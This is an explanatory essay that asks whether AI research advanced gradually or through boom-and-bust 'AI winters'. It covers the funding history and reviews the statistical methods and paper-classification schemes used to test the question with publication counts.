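# Has AI Research Advanced Gradually or in Booms and Busts? The Evidence from Publication Counts

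## The boom-and-bust account and the idea of testing it with counts

Artificial intelligence (AI) became a named research field in 1956, when a small group of scientists met for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in the United States. People usually describe its history since then as a cycle in which researchers promise a great deal, funders pay, the results disappoint, and money and interest decline until a new approach starts the next round. The low points are called AI winters, when funding and interest supposedly collapsed. The usual dates are 1974 to 1980 for the first winter and 1987 into the 1990s for the second.

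Garvey (2018) states the boom-and-bust account flatly in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, writing that the booms "have always been followed by busts". People who hold the rival, gradual account accept that money and publicity came and went, but think the research itself accumulated steadily. Researchers publish papers, join societies and register for conferences, and counting the records of this activity can help test whether research contracted during the AI winters or only the money and publicity did.

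### The standard story

Most of the field's founders worked on symbolic AI, programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules, much as a person works through a logical proof. In 1958 two of them, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new mathematical theorem. Garvey thinks predictions like these helped win over the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA), the US military's research funder, which became AI's main backer and remained so until the 1990s.

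In the usual account, the first setback came in machine translation. Three US government bodies had funded about a decade of work on it, and in 1964 the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to advise them. In *Language and Machines* (1966), the committee concluded that nobody had produced a useful machine translation of general scientific text without human help, and that there was no immediate prospect of one. In one test it cited, people reading physics in unedited machine translation were 21 percent slower than readers of a human translation, and their comprehension was 29 percent lower.

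Popular Science's *Another AI winter could usher in a dark period for artificial intelligence* describes an abrupt end to funding after the report, but Nelson (1967), writing in *Science* soon afterwards, noted that sponsors had been growing pessimistic and cutting funds for four or five years already. The committee also did not want all research to stop. Its chairman, John Pierce, feared that funders would take the report as a reason to end basic research into computers and language too, so he wrote a statement proposing that $2.5 to $3 million a year be spent on it.

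In Britain, the verdict came in the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician from outside AI, wrote the main survey in 1972 after two months of reading and talking to researchers, and four other scientists added comments. Lighthill wrote that the chairman of the Science Research Council, which funded university science, had commissioned the survey, though some later accounts say Parliament ordered it. John McCarthy, one of AI's founders, identifies the chairman as Brian Flowers in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*.

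Lighthill found some respectable progress in advanced automation and in computer models of the brain. He found much less in the work that was supposed to join the two, which he labelled "building robots". A general cause of the disappointments, in his view, was the combinatorial explosion: the number of possibilities a program has to consider grows explosively as its store of knowledge grows. The introduction to an online edition of the report describes a massive loss of confidence in AI among British academics and funders, which lasted almost a decade. But Lighthill's opening paragraph contains an awkward fact for anyone who equates funding with activity. The Council wanted a survey because it was receiving an increasing number of applications to do AI research. British researchers were asking for more just as their funder was turning against them. (Applications are not papers, of course,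 and the rise may well have stopped once the answer was no.)

The US Congress told ARPA to pay only for research with a military purpose. Popular Science dates this to 1969, while *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, a column by the historian Thomas Haigh in Communications of the ACM, dates the decisive law to 1973. Either way, the restriction hurt some laboratories badly. Garvey quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who remembered contracts worth two million dollars a year shrinking "to almost nothing".

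The second boom rested on expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. A "knowledge engineer" interviewed a specialist, wrote down candidate rules, ran them on test cases and went back to the specialist when the program made a mistake. The showpiece was XCON, which started with 480 rules and turned customers' orders for Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) computers into plans for the factory. DEC said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year, according to *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, Haigh's next column in Communications of the ACM. Start-ups multiplied. Japan announced its Fifth Generation computing project in 1981, and American researchers and officials presented it as a threat. DARPA responded in 1983 with the Strategic Computing Initiative, and Britain and the European Community also launched programmes.

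Then the boom ended. In 1987 the market collapsed for Lisp machines, expensive computers built to run the programming language AI researchers preferred. At the end of that year DARPA abandoned its effort to build a self-driving land vehicle. Companies that had bought software to replace experts found that they needed new experts to maintain it. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems, which few firms could afford.

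The eventual revival came from a different approach, neural networks. A neural network is a system of simulated neurons that learns from examples by adjusting the strength of the connections between neurons, so nobody has to write its rules. Researchers had built small ones in the 1950s and 1960s. Mainstream interest faded after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a critical book in 1969, then picked up in the mid-1980s, and neural networks took over the field in the 2010s under the name of deep learning. In between, much of this work went on under labels such as machine learning and pattern recognition, which makes AI papers harder to count.

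### The 1984 panel

Writers trace the phrase "AI winter" to a panel at the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), but they disagree about who said what. The October 2014 version of the Wikipedia article *AI winter* says Roger Schank and Marvin Minsky warned businesses that disappointment would certainly follow the boom. An encyclopedia entry, *AI Winter* (2021), credits the same two men with naming the coming bust.

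*The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), the published transcript, supports neither version. Minsky was not on the panel and is mentioned only because the journalist Mitchell Waldrop had just been at a seminar with him. The speaker who used the phrase was Drew McDermott of Yale, who introduced the session, and he treated it as already in circulation. He asked the audience to imagine that in five years the Strategic Computing Initiative had failed, the Japanese had given up, every start-up had gone under, and nobody could get money for anything connected with AI. Everybody, he added, "hurriedly changes the names of their research projects to something else". He said some people called this condition the "AI Winter", and that the phrase had prompted someone to ask him whether "nuclear winter" meant a cut in funding for nuclear weapons. He did not think this scenario,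 or even a milder version of it, was likely.

Later accounts also describe a chain reaction in which pessimism spreads from AI researchers to the press and then to funders. The encyclopedia entry credits this idea to the AI researcher Daniel Crevier. The panel's account was different. Schank called the press "completely and utterly irrelevant" and worried instead about big companies. He said they were filling AI groups with people who had read a book or two, and that when those groups failed to deliver, company presidents would complain to the top of the Defense Department.

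The rest of the panel was calmer. Ron Ohlander of DARPA expected a shake-out among companies but thought government funding would hold, and probably grow. Someone in the audience asked about DARPA's speech-understanding programme, which had ended in the mid-1970s to general disappointment. Ohlander, who knew of this only secondhand, replied that most of the agency's AI work had stayed intact. John McDermott, who had built XCON, described four kinds of mistaken expectations customers might have and could not see why any of them would make people stop paying for research. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State thought there might be an "AI dusk" and rather looked forward to it. The optimists turned out to be wrong about funding within a few years.

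Schank's other complaint is more relevant to whether research and money move together. An ARPA official had told him that the agency had more research money than researchers to give it to. Companies were offering large sums to anyone who would build products, and Schank saw fewer and fewer people working on the hard problems. In his account, the boom itself was hurting the science of AI in 1984. This was one person's impression, and Schank had just started a company himself. Chandrasekaran, by contrast, expected the next four or five years to be among the most exciting in research. Still, if Schank was even partly right, funding is a poor guide to how much research is being done, in good years as well as bad ones.

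### Winters without fixed dates

The 2014 Wikipedia article and *AI winter*, an entry on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, both date the AI winters to 1974–80 and 1987–93. Other accounts extend the second winter to 2000, and Haigh's 2024 column calls it a two-decade slump. Garvey dates the first winter from the start of the 1970s, when ARPA began cutting funding. Haigh says the idea of a 1970s winter comes more from online summaries than from scholarly history.

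People at the time also disagreed about when the second winter ended, as the announcements collected in the 2014 article show. Raj Reddy, as president of the AAAI, suggested in 1988 that the "mythical AI winter" might have turned into spring. James Hendler and Devika Subramanian declared spring in 1999, and the *New York Times* reported talk of another spring in 2005.

Publication counts can test the boom-and-bust account only loosely because the dates of the winters are imprecise. A drop in the number of papers in 1997 would support one version of the second winter but fall four years outside another. Writers date the winters mostly by funders' decisions, changes in the law and market failures, and all the events they use can be identified without consulting research journals.

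Haigh attributes this to who wrote the early histories. They were mostly insiders, and they arranged the story around shifts in government funding. The cuts of the 1970s fell hardest on a few famous laboratories that had depended on large, informal ARPA grants, and researchers from those laboratories later gave the keynotes and wrote the memoirs. A graduate student at a university that had never received ARPA money would have experienced the decade differently. Haigh therefore proposed looking at other measures, such as enrolment in AI courses, the number of researchers, conference attendance and the number of publications. He suspected that these would show a field turning steadily into an ordinary academic profession.

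### How a count works

Bibliometrics is the statistical study of publications, citations and similar records of research. Its data come from bibliographic databases such as Scopus, Web of Science and DBLP (a free index of computer science), which hold one record for each publication. A sparse record has the title, authors, year, and journal or conference. A fuller one adds the authors' institutions, an abstract, keywords, a subject category and a list of the works cited.

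To count AI papers by year, an analyst first needs a rule for which papers count as AI. The rule might require the words "artificial intelligence" in the title, abstract or keywords, or publication in one of a list of AI journals. The analyst applies the rule to a database of papers, removes duplicates and counts the remaining papers for each year. The resulting publication count depends on both the rule and the database, so a different rule can produce a different curve from the same database.

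Analysts usually summarise such a curve as an annual growth rate. From one year to the next this is the new count divided by the old one, minus 1. Over a longer stretch it is the constant rate that would carry the first count to the last:

g = (last count / first count)^(1/n) − 1

where n is the number of years between them. Growth at a constant rate g doubles the count every ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years, where ln is the natural logarithm. At 17 percent a year that is 0.693 divided by 0.157, or about 4.4 years. At 5 percent it is about 14 years.

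Universities in the United States awarded 2,388 bachelor's degrees in computer science in 1970–71 and 15,121 ten years later, according to figures Haigh gives for another purpose. That is growth of about 20 percent a year, or a doubling every 3.8 years. If AI papers had grown at 10 percent a year over the same decade, the field would have appeared to be doing well, but its share of computer science might still have shrunk because the discipline as a whole was growing much faster. Identifying a bust also requires yearly numbers, because a growth rate calculated from only the first and last figures can't show a slump in between.

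Membership figures are one of two other kinds of series that often appear beside paper counts. They come from bodies such as SIGART, the AI interest group that members of the Association for Computing Machinery formed in 1966. Their advantage is that members had to pay a subscription. But a subscriber may be a curious programmer who never publishes anything, and members can move between organisations. After the AAAI was founded in 1979, it gradually replaced SIGART as the centre of the field, so a later fall in SIGART's membership would not necessarily mean there were fewer people in AI.

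An Ngram series shows how often a phrase appears each year in Google's collection of scanned books, as a share of all phrases of the same length in that year's books. Haigh points out in a 2024 column that "expert systems" was as common as "artificial intelligence" by this measure in the late 1980s. This is decent evidence of how much authors were writing about expert systems, but weak evidence of how many people were researching them. An Ngram series reflects publicity more than a paper count does.

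### Why forecasters care

The EA Forum files its entry on AI winters alongside AI forecasting and AI scepticism, presumably because people can use the same history to support opposite forecasts. Those who expect another winter can point to two earlier booms that ended badly. In 2008, Hendler saw funders moving money from basic research to applications, thought it looked like the 1980s, and warned of a winter in the 2010s, but that decade brought deep learning instead. Others use the same decades to argue for continued growth. The inventor Ray Kurzweil argued in 2005 that the winter was long over, citing the many thousands of AI applications already used in ordinary industry.

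The busts of 1974 and 1987 are a very small sample. If research shrank along with funding in those years, a future collapse in investment would be a good reason to expect progress to stall. If researchers kept publishing at much the same rate despite the loss of funding, such a collapse would be a weaker reason, and forecasters would be wrong to treat every fall in investment as the start of a research winter.

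## What gradual and punctuated histories would look like in the data

People who say that AI research went through booms and busts may mean that output fell at times, that its growth slowed, or that AI lost ground to other sciences. A chart can rule out one of these without ruling out the others. Suppose AI researchers published 100 papers in 1974 and 130 in 1980. Output grew by about 4.5 percent a year. If it had been growing by 15 percent a year before 1974, growth slowed sharply, and if the rest of science was growing by 5 percent a year, AI's share of publications shrank slightly. Historians could fairly disagree about whether these numbers show an AI winter.

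### Six claims that need different evidence

| Claim | Series that tests it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly output fell | AI papers per year | The count holds steady or rises through the winter |
| Output grew more slowly | Growth rate of AI papers | The rate during the winter matches the rates before and after |
| AI's share of science fell | AI papers as a percentage of all papers in the same database | The percentage holds steady or rises |
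| Only funding or publicity fell | Budgets, press coverage or word frequencies, set beside paper counts | Papers fall too, after a delay, or funding never fell |
| The dominant methods changed abruptly | Papers on each method as a percentage of AI papers | Methods replace one another slowly, over decades |
| Capability advanced in jumps | Scores on a fixed task, measured every year | Scores improve by similar amounts each year |

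The strongest claim about papers is that yearly output fell, and it is also the easiest to refute. If output fell, growth must have slowed, and AI's share of science must have fallen too, unless the rest of science shrank at least as fast. But a falling share doesn't show that output fell, because the share can drop even in a year of record AI output.

Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz (2020), in *Growth rates of modern science*, combined publication counts from four large databases, one reaching back to 1665. They estimated that science had grown by 5.08 percent a year since 1952. If AI's output stayed flat for six years while science as a whole grew at that rate, AI's share of publications would fall by about a quarter.

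The gradual account is usually that only money and publicity fell. Supporting it requires one data series that falls, such as funding, and another that doesn't, such as paper counts. A rising paper count isn't enough on its own, because funding may not have fallen much outside the few laboratories that depended on ARPA grants.

Paper totals are weak evidence for or against the claims about methods and capability. Researchers can drop one method for another within a few years while the total rises smoothly, because papers on the new method replace those on the old one. And a paper count measures effort, so a sudden jump in what programs can do might not affect it.

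### What "punctuated" means

The word "punctuated" comes from the study of fossils. Palaeontologists had long expected new species to form by the slow, even transformation of whole populations. In 1972 Eldredge and Gould, in *Punctuated Equilibria*, named this view phyletic gradualism and argued against it. Fossils rarely show the smooth sequences that gradualism predicts. Darwin had attributed the gaps to an extremely imperfect geological record, and textbooks were still repeating his explanation a century later. Eldredge and Gould argued that many of the breaks are real, because new species arise quickly in small populations cut off at the edge of a species' range and then stay much the same for a very long time.

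Punctuated change in AI research would mean long stretches of little change broken by short periods of rapid change. A chart of the number of papers would look like a staircase. This differs from boom and bust because the number can level off after each rise without falling, so AI could have had a punctuated history without a winter.

Eldredge and Gould also thought gradualists had made their view almost impossible to refute, since any gap could be a hole in the record. One of their examples was a 1970 study of a line of fossil snails with an apparent jump in it. Its author thought a missing layer of sediment was the likely explanation, but cited nothing in the rocks that favoured this over a real jump. Similarly, a believer in steady growth in AI research can dismiss a dip in publications as a fault in the database, and a believer in AI winters can dismiss a smooth curve for the same reason.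 Either may be right, but they need separate evidence about the database, such as whether other fields dip in the same year.

### Steady growth and its rivals

The simplest version of the gradual account is exponential growth:

N(t) = N0 · exp(gt)

Here N(t) is the number of papers in year t, N0 is the number at the start, and g is a constant growth rate. This g is a continuous rate, so it comes out slightly lower than the annual percentage: 0.14 corresponds to about 15 percent a year. Taking logarithms gives

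ln N(t) = ln N0 + gt

which is a straight line with slope g. This is why analysts like to plot paper counts on a logarithmic scale. Steady percentage growth looks straight, and any step or bend is a departure from it.

A winter could shift the line down or change its slope. Output could drop at once by some fraction and then grow at the old rate, as it would if a few laboratories closed and the others carried on. The line would then step down and continue parallel to its old course. The growth rate g could instead fall, perhaps because departments admitted fewer students, which would bend the line without a step. The field would then grow more slowly if g stayed positive, stand still if g were zero, and shrink if g were negative.

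One equation covers both possibilities:

ln N(t) = a + gt + bD + c(t − T)D

T is the year the winter supposedly began, and D is 0 before T and 1 from then on. The coefficient b measures the step, and c measures the change in slope. Statisticians call this an interrupted time series model, and *Comparison of six statistical methods for interrupted time series studies* fits it to 190 published series. An analyst can also leave out the step or the change in slope. According to *Effect size quantification for interrupted time series analysis*, that choice should depend on a prior hypothesis about how the event works. Someone testing for a winter should therefore decide beforehand whether to expect a sudden drop in publications because laboratories closed, or slower growth because fewer students entered the field.

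Winters end, so a full model also needs the date when growth recovers. After that date, the line stays below its old course, because returning to the old growth rate doesn't make up for the lost years. The recovery also distinguishes a winter from the slowing growth of a maturing field. Derek de Solla Price, who pioneered the counting of scientific papers, thought growth would eventually slow as science ran short of people and money, giving an S-shaped curve. (For all publications together, Bornmann and colleagues found that a plain exponential fitted better.) A growth rate that fell gradually from 20 percent to 8 percent over forty years would be lower in the 1970s than in the 1960s, but it wouldn't be evidence of a winter.

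Some analysts use running totals instead of the yearly counts discussed so far, and a running total can't fall. If nobody published an AI paper for a decade, the total would stay flat. A bad slump therefore looks mild in such a series. When growth in the running total drops from 5 percent one year to 2.5 percent the next, yearly output has roughly halved. Bornmann and colleagues fitted their curves to running totals, so the effect of the Second World War on British science appears in their results as growth of 2.62 percent a year rather than a fall.

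Running totals also make a model look better than it is, because each total includes all the earlier ones, which smooths the curve. King, Domenech de Cellès and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this with simulated epidemics in *Avoidable errors in the modelling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens*. They fitted a standard model to cumulative case counts and calculated ranges that should have contained the true transmission rate 99 percent of the time, but did so about 25 percent of the time. They advise never fitting a model to accumulated data.

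### Why papers trail funding

Research funding takes years to produce papers. A laboratory that wins a grant has to hire and train people, set up equipment, get results, write them up, and get the papers through peer review. A doctoral student who starts when funding is plentiful may publish most of their work after the money has gone.

*Publication rates from biomedical and behavioral and social science R01s* reports an average wait of about 15 months for a first publication, based on about 27,000 grants from the US National Institutes of Health. In one Sloan Foundation programme, the number of active awards peaked in 2014 and the number of papers in 2016, according to *Network analysis to evaluate the impact of research funding*. *The Rise of Large Language Models* (2026), a study of US federal grants, finds that output typically peaks later than the first publication, two to four years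 after a grant begins, and then declines gradually. The study tracks grants from 2011 for 14 years. After the first two years, about half of the National Science Foundation's grants had yet to produce half of their eventual papers.

These figures come from recent decades and partly from biology and medicine, and ARPA's contracts of the 1970s may have worked differently. Still, they suggest that if funders cut AI in 1974, the number of papers should have started to fall around 1976 or 1977. The decline should be gradual even if the cut was sudden, because researchers keep publishing work from old grants for years.

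The drop in publications should probably also be proportionally smaller than the cut in funding. *The Impact of Research Funding on Knowledge Creation and Dissemination* (2020) compares Swiss researchers who won a grant with similar researchers who didn't. The grant added about one article in each of the following three years. If losing a grant has the opposite effect, researchers who lose one will publish less but won't stop publishing.

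If paper counts didn't dip in 1976, defenders of the boom-and-bust account can cite the lag and look for a dip in 1979 or 1982 instead. An analyst should therefore choose a lag before looking at the counts.

### Li, Liu and Deng's exponential curve

Li, Liu and Deng (2013), in *A brief network analysis of Artificial Intelligence publication*, offer apparently strong evidence for steady growth. In October 2013 they searched titles and keywords in IEEE Xplore, the online library of a large engineering society, for "AI", "data mining", "natural language processing" and synonyms. The search returned 610,051 papers published since 1940, about a sixth of the database. They fitted an exponential curve to the yearly counts and reported an adjusted R² of 0.9841. Adjusted R² is the fraction of the variation in the data that a curve accounts for, with a small penalty for the number of parameters, so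 1 would be a perfect fit. They concluded that output "seems not much affected by the events".

The events the paper refers to are the first electronic computers of the 1940s, and it never mentions AI winters. But a curve that fits 73 years of data this closely seems to leave little room for one.

The formula in their paper can't be right, though. It reads

papers = 1.156 · exp(year − 1935.596)

For 2013 the exponent is 77.4, and the formula gives about 4.8 × 10^33 papers. It also makes output grow 2.7-fold every year. Most likely 1.156 was meant to be the base of the power:

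papers = 1.156^(year − 1935.596)

This version gives about 75,000 papers for 2013 and about 553,000 for the whole period, reasonably close to the reported count of 610,051. It would mean that AI papers grew by 15.6 percent a year, doubling every 4.8 years.

So the growth is believable, but the high R² is still very weak evidence against a winter. Suppose a field's output grows by exactly 15 percent a year for fifty years, except in years 14 through 20, when it doesn't grow at all. The standstill leaves the field less than half the size it would otherwise have reached. Yet a straight line fitted to the logarithms of the 51 yearly counts has an R² of 0.987, slightly higher than the figure Li and colleagues reported. The line's slope corresponds to growth of 12.5 percent a year, which wasn't the field's growth rate in any year.

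An outright contraction doesn't lower R² much further. If output shrinks by 5 percent in each of those six years, or about a quarter in total, R² is still 0.973. R² stays high because it compares the errors with the total variation in the series, and when a series grows several hundredfold, nearly all of that variation is growth. Any line that climbs at about the right pace will account for most of it.

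Li and colleagues don't say whether they fitted their curve to the raw counts or to their logarithms. If they used the raw counts, the problem is worse. The corrected formula gives about 3,000 AI papers for all of 1974–80 and 75,000 for 2013 alone. If researchers had published nothing in those seven years, R² would have dropped by less than 0.0001.

Bornmann and colleagues also report R² values above 0.99, but they went on to compare models with one growth rate against models with several, using a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. The model with a single constant rate scored clearly worse. Science grew by 5.62 percent a year for most of the nineteenth century, by 3.78 percent from 1881 to 1952, and by 5.08 percent after that.

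### How to test for a winter

The simplest check is year-to-year growth. In the invented field, growth is 15 percent a year, then zero for six years, then 15 percent again, so the pause is easy to see. Real counts are noisier. If a database holds about 100 AI papers a year, chance alone typically moves the annual growth rate by about 16 percentage points in either direction. With 10,000 papers a year, the figure is 1.6 points. Conferences held every second year also make the counts zigzag. For the 1970s, when counts were small, averaging over about three years is safer, though it blurs short dips.

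Another check is the residuals, the gaps between the actual counts and the fitted line. If growth was steady, the counts should scatter above and below the line in no particular order. In the invented field, the count is 36 percent above the line in year 14, falls to 33 percent below it in year 20, and climbs to 30 percent above it by year 50. A pattern like this means one growth rate doesn't describe the series, however high the R².

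Structural-break tests make the comparison formal. The version for a known date is the Chow test. The analyst fits one line to the whole series, then fits separate lines to the years before and after the date, and calculates

F = [(S1 − S2) / k] / [S2 / (n − m)]

S1 is the sum of the squared errors with one line, S2 is the sum with two, and n is the number of years. For straight lines, k is 2, because both the level and the slope can change, and m is 4, the number of parameters in the two lines together. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the analyst concludes that there was a break only if F exceeds a critical value, which means the improvement is larger than chance would usually produce.

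This works only if the analyst chose the date without looking at the data. In *Searching for a Break in GNP*, Christiano (1988) simulated 1,000 series with no break in trend, modelled on US output from 1948 to 1987. He tested each series at the date with the largest F, as an analyst might after spotting a kink in a chart. The test should have found a false break in 5 percent of the series, but it found one in 98 percent. To reduce false alarms to 5 percent, the critical value had to rise from 3.1 to 10.2. The largest F in the real data was 6.14, so a break that had looked very convincing was well within the range of chance.

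The false alarms arose partly because the standard critical values are too low for short series, but correcting for that still left a false alarm rate of 65 percent. Even when Christiano searched only the six years from 1973 to 1978, the corrected test gave false alarms about 20 percent of the time. Historians of AI have a similar range of dates to choose from, since they place the decisive American cut anywhere from 1969 to 1974.

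A test for a break in publication counts needs a higher critical value when the analyst chooses the date after seeing the data, for example by noticing a dip in 1978 and then looking for a budget cut to explain it. An analyst can avoid this by choosing the dates before opening the database, taking 1974 and 1987 from the funding history and adding a lag of two or three years.

Researchers who don't want to commit to a date can calculate F for every candidate year and compare the largest value with a critical value that accounts for testing many years. *Structural Breaks*, a set of lecture notes (Hansen, 2012), recommends leaving out the first and last 15 percent of the series, where the results are unreliable. In a fifty-year series that starts in 1965, this excludes about the first seven years, including some of the proposed starting dates of the first winter.

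Short series are a problem for this test too. In Hansen's example, which uses about fifty years of quarterly US economic data, the probability of getting such a large result if there were no break was 0.8 percent by the standard calculation but 10.6 percent by a simulation better suited to small samples. AI has had a name only since 1956, so yearly counts provide at most about 70 values, only a few of them from before the first winter.

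Any of these tests is also worth running on all computer science papers in the same database. If the counts for AI and for all of computer science both show a break in the same year, the cause may have little to do with AI.

With so few early years of data, a test could easily miss a real slowdown, so failing to find a break isn't proof of steady growth. A more useful result is the range of growth rates consistent with the counts for the winter years. If growth had been 15 percent a year before the winter, a range of 8 to 16 percent during it would rule out a fall in output but leave open whether growth slowed. A range of −5 to 20 percent would leave both questions open.

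## Deciding which papers count as AI

The tests just described need a count of AI papers for each year, so analysts have to decide which papers to include. This can be hard even for famous papers. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published an article in *Nature* on backpropagation, a way of training neural networks with several layers of neurons. Today's AI systems depend on it, yet the article never mentions AI, as Galanos notes in *To Have Done with The Metaphor of Summers and Winters*, a history of AI and the internet. An analyst has to choose between today's idea of AI and the label the researchers themselves used. One article hardly affects the count, but the same choice arises for thousands of papers on neural networks, pattern recognition and speech.

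### How mistakes affect a growth rate

Any method of finding AI papers will select some that aren't about AI and miss some that are. Precision is the fraction of selected papers that are about AI. Recall is the fraction of all AI papers that the method selects. Suppose researchers published 1,000 AI papers in some year, and a method selects 900 papers, of which 720 are about AI. Its precision is 80 percent and its recall is 72 percent.

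The resulting count depends on both:

count = true number × recall / precision

If there are 1,000 AI papers and a method has a recall of 0.72 and a precision of 0.80, it will count 1,000 × 0.72 / 0.80 = 900. The total is nearly right despite hundreds of mistakes, because the wrongly included papers partly make up for the missing ones. A method can also get the total badly wrong every year and still give the right growth rate, as long as the ratio of recall to precision stays the same.

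The measured growth rate is wrong when that ratio changes. Suppose researchers gradually adopt new terms that aren't on an analyst's list, so that recall falls from 80 to 50 percent over six years while precision stays the same. A field growing by 8 percent a year would then appear not to grow, and a historian might mistake the change of vocabulary for an AI winter. Evaluations usually report a single precision and recall figure for the whole period, which can't show that recall fell.

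### Four methods

*Identifying AI Research* (2023) compares four methods of deciding which papers count as AI. Schoeberl, Toney and Dunham wrote it for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, and they wanted to study recent research. Each method has a weakness that matters mostly when studying older research.

Keyword search is the simplest: a paper counts if it contains at least one phrase from a list. The hard part is the list. Liu, Shapira and Yue (2021), in *Tracking developments in artificial intelligence research*, built theirs in stages. They searched Web of Science for "artificial intelligence", kept the papers in eight computing and robotics categories, and removed 818 that only applied AI to something else. To the remaining 8,604 they added 32,640 papers from 19 specialised AI journals, and then collected the most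 frequent keywords. Ten phrases became the core of the list. For each of the other 204 candidates they calculated a hit ratio:

hit ratio = papers with both the candidate and a core phrase / all papers with the candidate

They accepted a candidate at 70 percent or more and rejected it at 30 percent or less. For each candidate in between, they read 25 abstracts that contained it but no core phrase, and kept it if more than half were about AI.

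This is a sensible way to describe AI as it was in 2020. But the ratio pools papers from all years, and most of them are recent, so a phrase that AI researchers used in 1975 and other people use now would probably fail. The ten core phrases are also weighted towards recent AI. Six concern neural networks or learning, and only "expert system" clearly belongs to symbolic AI.

CSET's analysts also built their list from seed terms. It has 104 English and 35 Chinese phrases, including "knowledge based system" but not "expert system". That omission does little harm in a search of papers published since 2010, but it could hide much of the boom in a search of papers from 1985. Schoeberl and colleagues themselves warn that the terms most associated with AI changed between 2012 and 2022. *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (2025) describes the same problem over an even shorter period,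 2019 to 2024. It used a language model to identify papers on large language models, on the grounds that nobody could write a complete keyword list for such a fast-changing subject.

Subject categories let the analyst rely on a database's own classification. Web of Science mostly classifies whole journals, so an AI paper in a medical journal may not count. Journal lists pose another problem for historians, because a count based on one would partly measure how often publishers started new journals. Of the 19 journals that Liu and colleagues chose, only *Artificial Intelligence*, founded in 1970, existed during the first supposed winter.

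CSET tested a finer system called fields of study, which Microsoft developed for its academic database. A program scores how closely each paper's text matches text about each field from Wikipedia articles and the academic sources they cite. Schoeberl and colleagues counted a paper as AI if artificial intelligence or machine learning was among its three highest-scoring subfields. Wikipedia describes these fields as people understand them now, so this method also applies a present-day definition.

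A classifier learns what counts as AI from examples. CSET's examples came from arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, often before peer review. Researchers choose subject labels for their papers, and volunteer editors check them. The analysts treated six of the 40 computer science labels as AI: artificial intelligence, language, computer vision, machine learning, multiagent systems and robotics. They then trained a language model to tell papers with these labels from the others. Such a classifier is easy to keep up to date because researchers keep posting newly labelled papers. But AI papers only began to appear on arXiv in large numbers around 2010, and the training examples include none from either AI winter.

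The fourth method uses a program to sort papers into clusters according to which papers cite which. Analysts then count a whole cluster as AI if most of its papers look like AI, judging the English papers with an older classifier and the Chinese ones with keywords. This can pick up papers in other languages that a classifier can't process. CSET's map has more than 120,000 clusters. Each must have at least 50 papers, with at least five from the past five years, so the map would leave out a line of research that everyone abandoned in the 1980s.

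### The CSET comparison

Schoeberl and colleagues ran all four methods on 72.6 million publications from 2010 onwards. They also tested the methods on 88,305 papers from 13 leading AI conferences and on arXiv papers with expert labels.

| Method | Papers selected | Share no other method selected | Recall on conference papers | Precision on arXiv | Recall on arXiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 2,489,773 | 28% | 50% | 79% | 62% |
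| Fields of study | 2,719,355 | 22% | 44% | 80% | 64% |
| arXiv classifier | 2,711,210 | 23% | 81% | 89% | 87% |
| Citation clusters | 1,733,379 | 10% | 76% | 89% | 72% |

About 5 million papers were selected by at least one of the four methods. Of these, 2.6 million were selected by two or more, and only about 595,000, or 12 percent, by all four. Nearly half of the papers that might count as AI were therefore selected by only one method.

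Selecting papers by field of study gave almost the same total as using the arXiv classifier, with a difference of 0.3 percent, but only 56 percent of the papers in either set were also in the other. Two analysts with matching totals may therefore have counted quite different papers. The choice of method also affects conclusions about the papers. The share with an author at a Chinese institution, for example, ranged from 35 percent with citation clusters to 44 percent with keywords.

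A list that CSET's analysts had refined over two years missed half the papers from the field's leading conferences, and fields of study missed more than half. The classifier did best, but this test overstates the classifier's accuracy because its training data included many of the same papers. Perfect recall wouldn't be the right goal, because these conferences also include papers that few people would call AI. The classifier left out one such paper, a study of an anonymous online marketplace presented at a conference on the World Wide Web.

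The arXiv figures favour the classifier too, because it learned from the same kind of labels, although the analysts tested it on papers it hadn't seen. They recommend it for papers in English. This is good advice for counting recent papers, but their tests include nothing from before 2010, so they can't show which method works best for papers from 1974.

### Newer comparisons

Analysts can now have a language model read each paper and use its answers to check a cheaper method. Bianchini, Geuna and Shermatov (2025), in *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing*, checked a list of 203 keywords this way, using a model to read the full text of more than 120,000 papers whose authors had acknowledged using a supercomputer. If the model's answers are taken as correct, the keyword search had a precision of 79.4 percent and a recall of 62.1 percent. CSET reported almost exactly the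 same figures for its own keywords on arXiv. By the formula above, a search with these figures undercounts AI papers by about 22 percent.

Their list also shows how broad a careful definition can be. They started with 364 terms and removed the ones that seemed too general, but kept "virtual reality", which matched 192,000 papers published since 2000, and "unmanned aerial vehicle", which matched 107,000. "Expert system" matched about 71,000 and "neural network" 1.1 million.

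Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas (2026), in *When AI Meets Science*, provide rare evidence on whether classification mistakes change over time. They used a language model to identify the research methods described in abstracts and decide which were AI. As a check, they did the same with the full text of about 348,000 papers from the journal *PLOS One*. The model found AI methods in 2.1 percent of the abstracts and 7.6 percent of the full texts. The figures were 1.1 and 5.6 percent for papers up to 2019, and 4.6 and 12.4 percent for papers from 2020 to 2024.

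The share roughly quadrupled in the abstracts but only doubled in the full texts. Castro-Torres and colleagues consider the two trends consistent because both rise. They suggest that authors now report AI methods in more standard terms, which makes them easier to spot in an abstract. If so, some of the apparent growth comes from a change in how people write abstracts. Data from one journal aren't enough to confirm this, and Castro-Torres and colleagues didn't check the full-text results for false positives. But if the ratio of recall to precision can change this much within two decades, it has probably changed over seventy years as well.

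A better classifier can't fully settle which papers count as AI, because people disagree about what AI is. Castro-Torres and colleagues had three human coders read each of 911 abstracts. In 75.4 percent of cases, the coders agreed on whether the methods were AI. They had trouble with programs that adapt their behaviour without learning from data, and with reviews that discuss AI without using it.

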